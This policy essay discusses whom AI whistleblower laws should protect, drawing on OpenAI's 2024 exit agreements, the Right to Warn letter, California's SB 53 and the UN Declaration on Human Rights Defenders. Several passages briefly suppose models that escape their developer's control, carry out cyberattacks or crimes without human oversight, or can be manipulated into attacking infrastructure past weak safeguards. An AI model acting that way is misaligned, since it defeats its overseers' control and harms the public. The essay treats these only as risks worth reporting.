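# Who should be protected for raising AI safety concerns: employees, contractors, outside researchers, or anyone

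## How whistleblower protection works and who might need it in AI

Whistleblower protection laws forbid organisations from retaliating against people who report wrongdoing or danger. Retaliation means harming someone because they reported, such as by dismissing, blacklisting or suing them, or by cutting off their access. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes the standard case, in which an employee notices that their employer is breaking the law and tells the authorities. If the employer could then fire that employee, others would learn not to report.

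In AI, the person who notices a danger may not be an employee. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, may share its work with freelance testers, data-labelling firms and separate organisations that examine a model before release. Academics with only an ordinary user account also find flaws. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whom to protect from retaliation. People they leave out can still raise a safety concern, but they put their livelihoods at risk if the developer retaliates.

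The case for protecting whistleblowers rests on what insiders know. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that employees can detect AI risks far better than regulators can, and cites figures from other industries in which whistleblowers exposed 40% of fraud and internal audits exposed 16.5%. Those figures apply only loosely to AI, because fraud involves a broken rule and usually a money trail, and a warning about what a model might do often involves neither.

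### The Right to Warn letter

A contract dispute brought the subject to lawmakers' attention. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI's exit papers (2024) gave departing employees 60 days to sign a general release or lose their vested equity, the share in the company that they had already earned. Those who signed gave up legal claims against the company, including claims for whistleblowing and retaliation, and promised never to make disparaging statements calculated to harm its reputation. They also had to keep the terms secret from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, and the company could reclaim the equity after a breach.

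The release left people free to give information to state and federal agencies, but it restricted criticism addressed to anyone else, including the press, the public, and independent experts.

Kokotajlo refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity at nearly $2 million. In a forum thread started by the user simeon_c, Kokotajlo estimated it at about 85% of his family's net worth. He added that he was still not completely free to speak, because he had accepted confidentiality obligations when he joined.

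OpenAI backed down in May 2024, after press coverage. It told former employees in a memo, reported by NBC Los Angeles, that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so. It also released former employees from the non-disparagement terms, except where the promise was mutual. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that he had not known about the threat to equity. However, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, leaked documents showed that he and other executives had signed papers containing it. Kokotajlo kept his equity, though he could not have known that he would when he refused.

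A few weeks later he and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They asked AI companies for four commitments: to drop agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. By TIME's count, eleven of the thirteen signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI.

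The signatories accepted that companies could keep their trade secrets and that people should try an adequate confidential process, once one existed, before going public. Apart from the ban on gagging agreements, every commitment concerns "current and former employees", and none mentions contractors or outside testers.

### The parts of a whistleblower law

The personal scope of a whistleblower law is the set of people it protects. A statute that protects only "employees" covers an engineer on a developer's payroll but not a freelance tester who found the same flaw.

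The material scope of a whistleblower law determines which subjects a protected report can cover. If the law covers only reports of illegal conduct, it protects an employee who reveals that a developer lied to a regulator, but not one who reveals that a lawfully released model gives good advice on making a pathogen.

Most modern proposals protect people whose reports turn out to be wrong, as long as they reasonably believed what they reported. Ganz and Koch ask whether a reasonable person with similar expertise, in equivalent circumstances, would have believed the same thing. A biologist who warns that a model can help build a weapon would keep her protection even if later laboratory work showed that the model's instructions fail.

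Protection can depend on the reporting channel, the route a report has to take. A researcher might be protected for telling a manager or a regulator about a failed safety test, but not for posting the result online. Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues that this feature of US law punishes workers for choosing the wrong audience. A channel may also accept reports from people the law does not protect. In September 2026 New York's attorney general invited AI workers "and others with information about possible violations" to use an anonymous portal, as Fingerlakes1.com reported in *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Sending a report through the portal does not by itself give someone a claim against a company that retaliates.

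A court or agency can remedy retaliation by ordering reinstatement, back pay, compensation, legal fees, and sometimes an early halt to the retaliation while the case proceeds. In AI, equity complicates the calculation of lost pay. Self-reported data cited by Ganz and Koch put median pay for engineers at Anthropic, another frontier developer, at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. A remedy that counted only lost salary would replace roughly half of that pay. They think courts would probably let a whistleblower recover lost equity, but they want this written into statute so that people deciding whether to report can rely on it.

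Employers seldom admit to retaliating, so the outcome of a claim depends a good deal on who bears the burden of proof. Under the rule that Ganz and Koch recommend, the whistleblower must show that the report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the punishment, though it need not have been the only or main cause. The employer can then rebut the claim only by showing with "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard, that it would have done the same thing without the report.

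A disputed dismissal at OpenAI shows why the rule matters. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI denied any connection and said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. If a statute with this rule covered her objection, the timing would help her show that the objection was a contributing factor in her dismissal, and OpenAI would then have to prove its own account to the stricter standard. Without the rule, she might have to prove that OpenAI would have kept her if she hadn't objected, using evidence that is mostly in the company's files.

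### Dangers that break no law

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argues that ordinary whistleblower protections fall short because they deal with illegal conduct, and many of the dangers it describes were not yet regulated.

No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in the United States. Congress has instead legislated subject by subject. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Workers Seek Whistleblower Cover to Expose Emerging Threats* lists tax evasion, money laundering, foreign bribery and health-insurance fraud, and the Institute for Law & AI adds railroads, food and workplace safety. An AI researcher's concern has to fall under one of these laws to be protected. OpenAI staff used this route in 2024, when their lawyers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, that the company's non-disclosure agreements violated securities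 rules. Because that argument was about the contracts, it would not have helped someone who was worried about the model.

State law fills some of the gaps. California's general statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, matters most because most frontier developers have their headquarters there, and the Institute regards it as strong. It protects people who report a violation of any federal, state or local law, either to the government or inside the company, but not people who report a danger that breaks no law.

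Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, give an example. A company's routine safety test shows that its new model can be manipulated into planning and carrying out cyberattacks capable of crippling critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think anyone could get around, publicly misstates the test results and releases the model. An employee confidentially reports the real results to a government agency. After a disaster, an inventive prosecutor might find a charge that holds up in court, but before one, nobody can be sure that the company's conduct is illegal. The employee therefore can't be sure of any legal recourse if the company fires her.

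Trade secret law has the same gap. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The employee in the example might therefore be sued over the documents as well as losing her job.

Lawmakers already have models for protecting people who report dangers that break no law. Federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and Illinois and New York have comparable rules for private workers. California's SB 53 of 2025 also covers some dangers of this kind, as would the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in Congress that year.

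Bullock and Arnold concede that even the wider standard would probably not cover fears of highly speculative future harm. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 illustrates this limit. Coxon left after four months, two months before his equity would have vested, and wrote publicly that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Yet he told reporters, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Nobody is known to have retaliated against him. If someone had, extending protection to more categories of people would not have helped him, because the obstacles would have been the subject of his warning and the audience he chose.

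### The people who might need protection

Employees usually see the most. Members of a safety team know what the tests found and whether managers acted on the findings. A security engineer knows how easily an intruder could steal the model, and someone in communications may see a bad result reworded to sound reassuring. The developer can fire, demote or refuse to promote any of them, and a foreign worker who is fired can also lose their visa. Safety staff face an extra difficulty, which lawyers call duty speech. Because finding risks is their job, an employer may argue that a report was ordinary work rather than whistleblowing.

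Former employees still know what they learned up to the day they left, and the company can no longer fire them. But as the OpenAI papers showed, it may still control their equity and hold them to agreements they signed. It can also sue them over confidentiality or warn prospective employers against hiring them.

Independent contractors include red-teamers, whom a developer hires to attack a model and find its weaknesses. They may know one system very well but know little about how the company responded to their findings. A developer that dislikes a report can stop offering them work, which looks much like the normal end of a contract. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call the coverage of contractors and similar parties a central question for AI. They expect broader coverage to increase both accountability and costs, since developers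 might have to build extra reporting channels for people outside the company.

Labour vendors supply workers who label data and review what models produce. In 2021 and 2022, 51 annotators in Nairobi did this for ChatGPT as employees of a subcontractor, Sama, reading graphic and violent material for less than $2 an hour. Such workers see harmful content and the instructions for handling it, often before anyone at the developer looks closely. Although the developer does not employ them, it can punish them indirectly by asking the vendor to take a worker off the project or by moving the whole contract elsewhere.

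Outside evaluators work at separate organisations that test a developer's models under an agreement, paid or unpaid. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) describes how they can notice a developer publishing only flattering results, a test designed to understate what a model can do, or a release that went ahead despite serious warnings. The developer cannot fire them, but it can refuse their organisation access to the next model, which puts their colleagues' work at risk and gives their employer a motive to discourage the report.

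Unaffiliated researchers have no agreement with the developer beyond the ordinary terms of use. They see only a model's outward behavior and cannot tell whether the company already knew of a flaw, but they are numerous and independent of the developer. Bommasani and colleagues found that terms of service often prohibit safety research, so a researcher who demonstrates a flaw risks a ban or legal action. Reinstatement and back pay don't help these researchers because the developer never employed them. The usual proposal for this group is a safe harbor, a promise or rule that good-faith research will not lead to legal action or loss of an account.

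### Three definitions

Proposals take one of three positions on whom an AI safety law should protect. An open definition protects anyone who raises a concern, whatever their job, contract or qualifications, much as the 1998 UN Declaration on Human Rights Defenders applies to anyone who promotes human rights. A role-based definition protects only employees with specified safety duties. SB 53 took this approach after late amendments narrowed eligibility, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. A work-based definition protects everyone who learned of the matter through work or agreed access, including the developer's engineers and outside evaluators it has never paid.

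## The case for protecting anyone who raises a concern

The open definition is modeled on human rights law. On 9 December 1998 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on the right and responsibility of individuals and groups to promote and protect human rights. Lawyers and campaigners call it the Declaration on Human Rights Defenders, although the phrase "human rights defender" does not appear in it.

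### The text of the Declaration

Article 1 of the UN Declaration on Human Rights Defenders gives "everyone" the right, alone or with others, to promote human rights and work to protect them, at home and internationally. The right does not depend on employment, training or membership of an organisation. Under later articles, it includes forming groups, publishing information, proposing new human rights ideas and complaining about officials.

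Under Article 11, everyone may lawfully practise their occupation, but people whose profession can affect the dignity, rights or freedoms of others have a duty to respect those rights and follow the relevant professional standards. The Lawyers Committee for Human Rights' *Protecting Human Rights Defenders*, an analysis by a group that joined the drafting in 1995, mentions doctors, lawyers, judges, prosecutors and police. The wording also fits an engineer who trains a frontier model. Article 10 might help the same engineer, since it forbids punishing anyone who refuses to take part in a human rights violation.

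Article 12 requires states to protect everyone against violence, threats, retaliation, discrimination and pressure that result from legitimately exercising these rights. Under Article 9, a victim can complain to an independent authority and obtain redress, including any compensation due. Article 17 lets governments limit the rights, but only by law, in line with their international obligations, and to protect other people's rights, morality, public order or the general welfare in a democratic society. A trade secret law could probably meet that test, but a rule that stopped staff from ever discussing a company's risks probably could not.

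The Declaration is not a binding treaty. *Human Rights Defenders*, a 2004 United Nations booklet better known as Fact Sheet 29, describes it as restating rights from binding treaties in a form that is easier to apply to defenders. Nearly all of the Declaration's practical duties fall on states, which are supposed to pass laws, investigate violations and provide remedies.

### The dispute over defenders' duties

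Governments negotiated the Declaration for more than thirteen years, and much of the argument was about what defenders would owe in return for their rights. According to Wille and Spannagel, in *The history of the UN Declaration on Human Rights Defenders*, Western governments and campaign groups wanted the text to leave out individuals' obligations entirely. Opposing governments repeatedly responded to proposals for specific rights by emphasizing duties. Cuba, China and Syria also tried to limit the Declaration to people defending their own rights. Amnesty International and others thought this would make the text meaningless, and the attempt failed. If it had succeeded, the Declaration would be of little use as a model for AI, where most people who give warnings are worried about what a system will do to somebody else.

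According to the Lawyers Committee for Human Rights, campaign groups and many governments rejected a proposed list of duties meant to "counter-balance" defenders' rights. The compromise was Article 18, which says that everyone has duties towards the community but doesn't list them. One earlier draft would have forbidden defenders to ignore the historical, cultural and religious backgrounds of the societies they worked in. The final Article 16 says only that they should bear those backgrounds in mind, and the negotiators accepted it on the understanding that this is a mental process and restricts nobody.

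Supporters of a strong text also chose not to seek a definition of a defender. According to Wille and Spannagel, they doubted that any wording would cover all the people and activities that needed covering, and they feared that hostile governments would use the discussion to add limits. Those governments kept objecting after the vote. Egypt immediately made a statement for 26 countries rejecting any interpretation that created rights not found in domestic law, and Russia still tries to remove the term "human rights defender" from new resolutions.

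The drafters left the wording open partly as a tactic, because they expected that whoever wrote the definition would use it to exclude their own critics. That makes the wording a better precedent for AI than a statement of principle would be. Something similar happened in California, where the San Francisco Public Press found that SB 53's sponsor made or accepted the narrowing amendments while bargaining with industry in the final weeks before passage.

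### A definition based on activity

Fact Sheet 29, published six years after the vote, defines defenders "above all by what they do". A commercial lawyer is not normally a defender but becomes one while working on a case that protects human rights, as does a journalist while reporting on abuses. The definition also covers people acting outside any job, such as a villager who organises a demonstration against factory waste on the community's farmland. The villager closely resembles someone who warns about an AI product they had no part in making, because the hazard is industrial, a private company may be responsible, and the person complaining has never worked there.

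According to the booklet, defenders need no "qualification" but must meet three minimum standards. They must accept that human rights are universal, so someone who defends men's rights but denies that women have equal rights does not count. They must act peacefully. Their concern must also fall within the scope of human rights, though they need not be right about it. For example, members of a group protesting that a rural community owns the land it has farmed for generations are defenders even if they are wrong about who owns it.

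Most whistleblower proposals protect a mistaken report only if the belief behind it was reasonable. The United Nations booklet sets no such condition for recognising someone as a defender. The condition is unnecessary there because recognition places little burden on other people. A statute that lets the same person sue a company would need the stricter test.

The universality standard in Fact Sheet 29 would work badly for AI. Suppose a laboratory technician finds that a model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen, but he also holds ugly views about women. He would not count as a defender under that standard, even though nobody worried about the pathogen would want to deny him protection.

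### Koula's objections

Koula (2019), in *The UN Definition of Human Rights Defenders*, accepts that anyone should be able to qualify as a defender, but argues that this guidance is so vague that governments applying it can exclude people who oppose them. COPINH, for example, is an organisation in Honduras that campaigns for indigenous land rights. The government and companies whose interests it threatens dismiss its arguments as frivolous, and its members have been threatened and murdered. The booklet's rule that a defender need not be right is supposed to help such groups, but Koula thinks that mentioning validity at all encourages officials to judge it. She would drop the standard and ask only whether the person intends to advance human rights.

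She would also relax the other two. Someone who rejects a particular right for religious reasons could still qualify as long as they don't violate it, and a peaceful protester who hits back at brutal policing would still count as a defender. Protection International's *Critical approach to the right to defend human rights* adds that nobody should expect defenders to be neutral, since the struggles they join affect them. An AI law would have to accept this too. People who report a developer may dislike its managers, work for a rival or belong to a campaign against the whole industry, but their motives don't change whether a safety test failed.

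Koula would add the condition that a defender's work must expose them to harm, which can include losing a job. She cites the more than 4,000 academics expelled from Turkish universities, many of whom had criticised the government. Fact Sheet 29 counts an architect who designs with human rights in mind as a defender, but Koula would do so only if that choice put the architect in danger of harm or stigma. The reason is that a protection service will be slower to reach people in danger if it cannot tell them from sympathisers.

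That worry has some basis. The Stimson Center's *Protecting Those Who Protect Human Rights* reports that the UN Special Rapporteur on human rights defenders, the independent expert who follows up such cases, had one supporting staff member, received hundreds of allegations a month, and could act on only a small proportion of them. An AI hotline open to the whole public could easily receive more reports than it could act on, too.

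An anti-retaliation statute already contains Koula's condition, because it does nothing for a person until somebody punishes or threatens them for a report. Millions of people could be eligible under an open definition, but nearly all of them would create no work for a court because they would never suffer retaliation. Her objection therefore applies much more to services that cost money for each person who asks, such as legal advice or emergency help, than to the right to sue.

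### The 2024 wording

Eighteen human rights organisations later wrote a supplement to the Declaration, which the International Service for Human Rights published as *Declaration on Human Rights Defenders +25* (2024). More than 736 defenders contributed, and a meeting of defenders and legal experts in Bangkok adopted the text unanimously. The supplement defines a defender as any person, group or organ of society that "acts or seeks to act" to promote or protect human rights, at any level from local to international. According to a note in the text, nobody should have to register to have this status.

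The supplement relies heavily on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. In *Baraona Bray v. Chile* (2022), the court called the category "broad and flexible due to the very nature of this activity". In a Colombian case the next year, it held that the work may be occasional or permanent, public or private, and done alone or with others. It also recognised an independent right to defend human rights, which a state can violate. These rulings give the open definition a legal basis that it lacked in 1998, but not in the United States, where most frontier developers are based, because the country has never ratified the convention that the court enforces.

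In the supplement, "peaceful" does not mean "lawful", because oppressive governments make legitimate work illegal. Under that definition, a tester who breaks a confidentiality agreement to reveal a dangerous result has acted peacefully, and so has an outsider who breaks into a developer's servers to prove that someone could steal the model. Human rights groups have good reason to keep the distinction, but a legislature that copied it into an AI statute would have to add rules about how people may obtain information.

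### What happens when defenders need credentials

Some countries have turned the Declaration into national law and then asked defenders to identify themselves. Mali began with a general statute, *Act N°2018-003 Relating to Human Rights Defenders* (2018). A decree followed in February 2020, and a decision in September 2021 set rules for granting and withdrawing a professional card. Front Line Defenders and three other organisations welcomed the decree as a step towards real protection but noted concerns that defenders would need a card or badge. Those concerns were justified, because the decree and the decision confine the law to a small subset of defenders, according to ISHR's country page *Mali*.

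The title of the Democratic Republic of Congo's law (2023) on the "protection and responsibility" of the human rights defender reflects the old argument about duties. Under Article 7, the national human rights commission has created a directory of defenders. According to the Congolese press agency in ACP's *DRC*, a person registers by sending the commission a request, a completed form and a copy of an identity document, and receives a national identification number.

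Congolese groups warn in Avocats Sans Frontières' *Civil society organizations voice concerns over the registration of human rights defenders* that the directory could become an administrative restriction, and they ask that the law protect all defenders. Environmental activists quoted in Global Green News' *feeling insecure human rights defenders call for a review of the law* object to having to identify themselves and to articles that set special criminal penalties for defenders. A register looks more threatening alongside offences that only defenders can commit. In a statement on the Congolese act, however, Protection International (2023) welcomed the spread of national defender laws as an important first step.

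These criticisms are about what the rules allow, and they don't include figures on how many people officials have turned away. They still point to a weakness in any credential, since whoever issues it can refuse or revoke it. In both countries the issuer is part of the state, which is what defenders most often criticise. A role-based definition in AI law would give developers similar power. A company decides which of its employees have safety duties, so it would also decide, perhaps unintentionally, which of them the law protects.

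### Screening the complaint: the Aarhus mechanism

Protection can be open to anyone, regardless of credentials, if screening happens later. The Aarhus Convention, a binding 1998 treaty drawn up mainly by European countries, gives the public rights to environmental information, participation in decisions and access to justice. Article 3(8) requires each member state to ensure that nobody is penalized, persecuted or harassed for using those rights. In 2021 the member states added a rapid-response mechanism run by a Special Rapporteur on Environmental Defenders. Michel Forst became the first rapporteur in 2022.

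Any member of the public can complain to the Special Rapporteur, for themselves or someone else, without a card, a job or a place in a register. The Special Rapporteur judges the complaint itself, and can reject it if it is anonymous, abuses the right to complain, is manifestly unreasonable or falls outside the treaty. Complainants who fear exposure can ask for confidentiality, but they must give the Special Rapporteur a name.

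An AI regulator could adopt these rules almost unchanged for a reporting or protection service. They would be less useful in a lawsuit, because the Special Rapporteur can press a government, publicly or through diplomatic channels, to stop the harassment but cannot order a company to pay damages or rehire anyone. The treaty also covers only environmental matters, and the United States has not joined it.

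### Carrying the open definition over to AI

In 2015, David Kaye, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, proposed defining a whistleblower as a person who exposes information that they reasonably believe, when they disclose it, to be true and to reveal a threat or harm to a specified public interest. Examples include breaches of law, abuse of authority, and harm to the environment, public health or public safety. The definition does not require the person to be an employee, whereas the EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who learned of a breach through their work.

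Kaye's version avoids the main faults that Koula finds in the UN's. It replaces the loose question of whether someone is defending human rights with a list of public interests that a legislature would have to specify, and it requires reasonable belief. It also leaves out the universality requirement, so the technician with ugly views would still be protected. Koula's criticisms concern the vague standards attached to the definition and hardly touch the word "everyone". An AI statute could therefore cover anyone who raises a concern while defining precisely which concerns qualify. For example, it could protect any person who reasonably believes that a frontier model poses a substantial danger to public safety.

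One argument for protecting anyone who raises a concern is that a warning is useful because of what it contains. The developer, the regulator and the public can all check a reproducible flaw without knowing who found it. If a retired chemist and a salaried safety researcher both show that a model will help design a nerve agent, the public has the same interest in hearing from each of them, but a law that protects only the researcher gives the developer a reason to threaten the chemist.

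An open definition also means people don't have to work out their legal status before they speak. Koula observes that defenders who don't know whether they qualify may be reluctant to report abuses. In AI, someone might label data through a vendor, test models on weekends for a small fee and hold an unpaid university post, and it may be unclear which of these roles a narrower law would cover. If everyone qualifies, a person thinking of coming forward has to consider only the danger and the evidence for it.

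The AI industry also reorganises quickly, and a statute that lists protected roles describes the companies that existed when legislators wrote it. The drafters of 1998 gave up on a definition partly because they could not foresee everyone it would need to cover, and legislators dealing with AI are hardly better placed. Companies could also move sensitive work to whichever group the list leaves out.

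The Signals Network, a US non-profit that represents technology whistleblowers, has taken this side in the argument over SB 53. Margaux Ewen, who directs its whistleblower protection programme, told the San Francisco Public Press that the "broadest possible scope" is always the most protective, both for whistleblowers and for people affected by the technology. The network had supported an early draft that covered employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. Her principle goes further than that draft, because the broadest possible scope would also include people with no tie to a company.

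Ewen's "always" is too strong, because legislators trade one provision against another. A sponsor who insists on protecting everyone may have to accept a shorter list of reportable dangers or weaker remedies, and an engineer could then be worse off than under a narrower law with better terms. Ewen's claim is stronger if the rest of the statute stays the same, because a wider definition of who is protected cannot then take protection away from anyone who already had it. The remaining objection is the burden it might place on companies and courts, including the work of dealing with false or malicious reports.

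California's health care whistleblower statute shows that a legislature can protect people outside the workforce in an industry where safety matters. It covers patients as well as employees, medical workers and contractors, and they can report suspected unsafe care even if it breaks no law. Patients usually have no medical training, but they see the danger up close and have something to lose if the hospital retaliates. A person who uses an AI model every day is in a comparable position, though usually a less vulnerable one. The statute does not extend to everyone who raises a concern, since patients still have a relationship with the hospital.

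### State duties and private companies

The analogy is weakest on who owes the protection. Suppose a developer bans an independent researcher and threatens to sue her after she publishes a dangerous flaw. If she counts as a human rights defender, she can write to the UN's Special Rapporteur, who may send a letter to her government. Under the procedure in Fact Sheet 29, the Rapporteur uses the letter to ask the authorities to investigate, and it normally stays confidential until the end of the reporting year. The government can ignore the letter, and the developer need not receive a copy. Under a whistleblower statute, she would bring a claim against the developer itself before a court or agency.

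The Declaration is still relevant to companies. The United Nations booklet lists transnational corporations among those implicated in attacks on defenders, and Article 12 requires protection from retaliation regardless of who retaliates. Article 2 requires states to pass whatever legislation is needed to make the rights effective. A government that outlawed retaliation by AI developers against anyone who warned of a threat to life would be implementing the Declaration. The Declaration doesn't specify what form a legal claim should take or how many people should be able to bring one.

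A second and deeper difference is that the Declaration creates no new rights. It applies freedoms that everyone already has, such as speech and association, so "everyone" is the natural subject. Whistleblower law gives people something extra, since it can release an employee from a confidentiality promise or override an employer's ordinary freedom to dismiss her. A member of the public has made no such promise and has no job at the company, so much of the usual protection would not help them. A supporter of the open definition can reply that outsiders need a different sort of protection, against lawsuits and bans, and that a statute could supply it. But if outsiders need different protection, extending the word "employee" to "anyone" in an existing law would achieve rather little by itself.

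Companies may also say that they cannot respect a category that isn't clearly defined. Adidas, which has a policy of not interfering with defenders even when they criticise its business, complained in 2016 that the Declaration does not make clear who counts as a defender. Koula reports that the company said this made defenders harder to protect. The complaint is fair for a company that wants to support defenders, because it has to decide whom to help. It has less force against a ban on retaliation, because a developer doesn't need a list of every possible whistleblower to refrain from punishing someone for a report. It only has to know why it is acting against that person, and it normally knows that.

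### Whether warning of AI danger already counts

If raising an alarm about AI is a way of defending human rights, the Declaration already covers the people who do it, and the only gap is in enforcement. Much of this work plainly qualifies. The booklet mentions the rights to life, health and non-discrimination, and its examples of human rights concerns range from torture to toxic waste. According to the booklet, people can be defenders without using the words "human rights", and many who work on health, housing or development don't use them. Someone who reveals that a model discriminates against job applicants, or that it can help a terrorist make a pathogen, fits this description. Amnesty International lists whistleblowers among the people who may be defenders.

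Even the most speculative warnings would probably qualify. Jacob Coxon's warning when he left Anthropic would be hard to fit into any current whistleblower statute, but it concerns the right to life, he made it peacefully, and Fact Sheet 29 does not require him to be correct. It is less clear whether other safety concerns would qualify. A complaint that a developer trained a model on the answers to a benchmark, or changed its board's voting rules, might matter a great deal to safety without directly involving anyone's human rights.

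Article 12 also limits its specific promise of protection to people who oppose harmful acts and omissions "attributable to States", or violence by groups or individuals that affects human rights. A company that releases an unsafe model has not committed violence in the ordinary sense. A lawyer could argue that the state's failure to regulate the company was the omission, or could rely on the article's general ban on retaliation. Either argument would concern the government's obligations, and a researcher in San Francisco could not use it to sue the developer that had cut her off.

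## The case for protecting only named safety staff

California took almost the opposite approach to an open definition. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and every frontier developer to report serious incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers, but when the danger they report doesn't involve a violation of the law, it protects only employees with particular safety duties.

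### Two tiers of protection

Labor Code section 1102.5 already protected all employees who report a violation of law, and SB 53 gave them more violations to report. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists several, including making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, failing to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and failing to follow the company's own safety plan.

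For dangers that break no law, SB 53 protects only a "covered employee". FindLaw's text of Labor Code section 1107 defines the term as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. They can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. SB 53 does not protect reports to the press.

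Suppose a product engineer and a member of the safety team both see test results suggesting that a new model could escape its developer's control. If the company publicly lies about the results, it has broken SB 53, and either of them can report it. If the company describes the results honestly, follows its own plan and releases the model anyway, it may have broken no law. The safety team member can still report the danger, but SB 53 does not protect the engineer for doing so.

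Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries to officers and directors. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the burden of proof shifts to the developer, much as Ganz and Koch recommend. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the state Labor Commissioner can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, while other violations of SB 53 can carry penalties of up to $1 million.

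### The threshold for catastrophic risk

Under section 1107, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in similar form and from lawful activity of the federal government.

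Each condition rules out some serious warnings. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and a model that threatened hundreds of people in separate incidents might not either. The definition also excludes cyberattacks of any size that a person directs. Bullock and Arnold give the example of a company that misstates how easily people can manipulate its model into attacking infrastructure. Any employee could report the false statement if the model would carry out the attack unsupervised, because the statement would then concern a catastrophic risk. If a person would direct the attack, SB 53 might not help even a member of the safety team.

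Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that supported an early draft, told the San Francisco Public Press that whistleblowers would need "a crystal ball" to prove that a risk would cause enough damage. She overstates the difficulty, since the law requires reasonable cause to believe, not proof. The newspaper's comparison table also wrongly lists SB 53 as offering no protection before harm occurs, when a covered employee can report a foreseeable risk. Still, it is hard to estimate how many people a new kind of failure would kill, and the Institute worries that the threshold will discourage reporting.

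### How California narrowed the definition

State senator Scott Wiener first tried to regulate frontier models with SB 1047 in 2024. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the bill would have protected any employee, contractor, adviser or board member who reported a risk of serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, after 165 industry-side opponents had campaigned against it. In the parts of his veto message that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quotes, he did not mention whistleblowers but objected that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

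Newsom then commissioned an expert group, whose report Bommasani, Singer and colleagues published in June 2025. They observed that a developer can release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, and suggested that legislators consider protecting good-faith reports of risk. The San Francisco Public Press says the group recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well. This slightly overstates the report, which leaves the question of wider coverage open.

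An early 2025 draft of SB 53, archived in AGORA's collection of AI legislation as *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), protected all of a developer's employees and corporate officers, whatever their duties. It also protected contractors and unpaid advisers, but only those involved in "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical harm. The final law drops contractors and advisers and uses almost the same phrase to limit which employees it protects.

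The early draft protected fewer contractors than it appeared to, and probably excluded freelance testers. It defined a contractor as a firm and its responsible managing officer, along with managers whom the Labor Commissioner had found responsible for willfully violating the law.

By July the bill covered contractors and had a separate clause for firms that help a developer assess catastrophic risk. According to the committee's July analysis, a developer could not use a contract to stop such a firm or its staff from giving information to the authorities. The clause did not prohibit retaliation, so a developer could still have dropped an evaluator that reported it.

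Legislators rewrote the bill between 2 and 5 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed removing contractors among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", and noted that red-teamers and auditors would now have no protection. Another change broadened the bill by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 people to 50. The committee heard the amended bill on 11 September. According to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), each side could call two witnesses, who had two minutes each.

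Wiener has not explained why the definition changed. Soon after the bill passed, he told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people and organizations involved. Most of the arguments for the narrower wording therefore come from other people.

### Better-informed reports

The Institute for Law & AI criticizes much of the definition but sees one advantage in it. Employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents are probably best placed to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed. For example, a safety tester can tell whether an alarming result comes from a new danger, a known flaw or a badly designed test, while an accountant who hears about the result probably cannot.

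The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) used similar reasoning to support the broader early draft. It argued that most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate these models, and that insiders can recognize risks that non-specialists would miss. A supporter of the narrow definition can add that an office with little expertise will struggle to sort good reports from bad ones. The attorney general's office might find five reports from safety engineers more useful than five hundred from the whole company.

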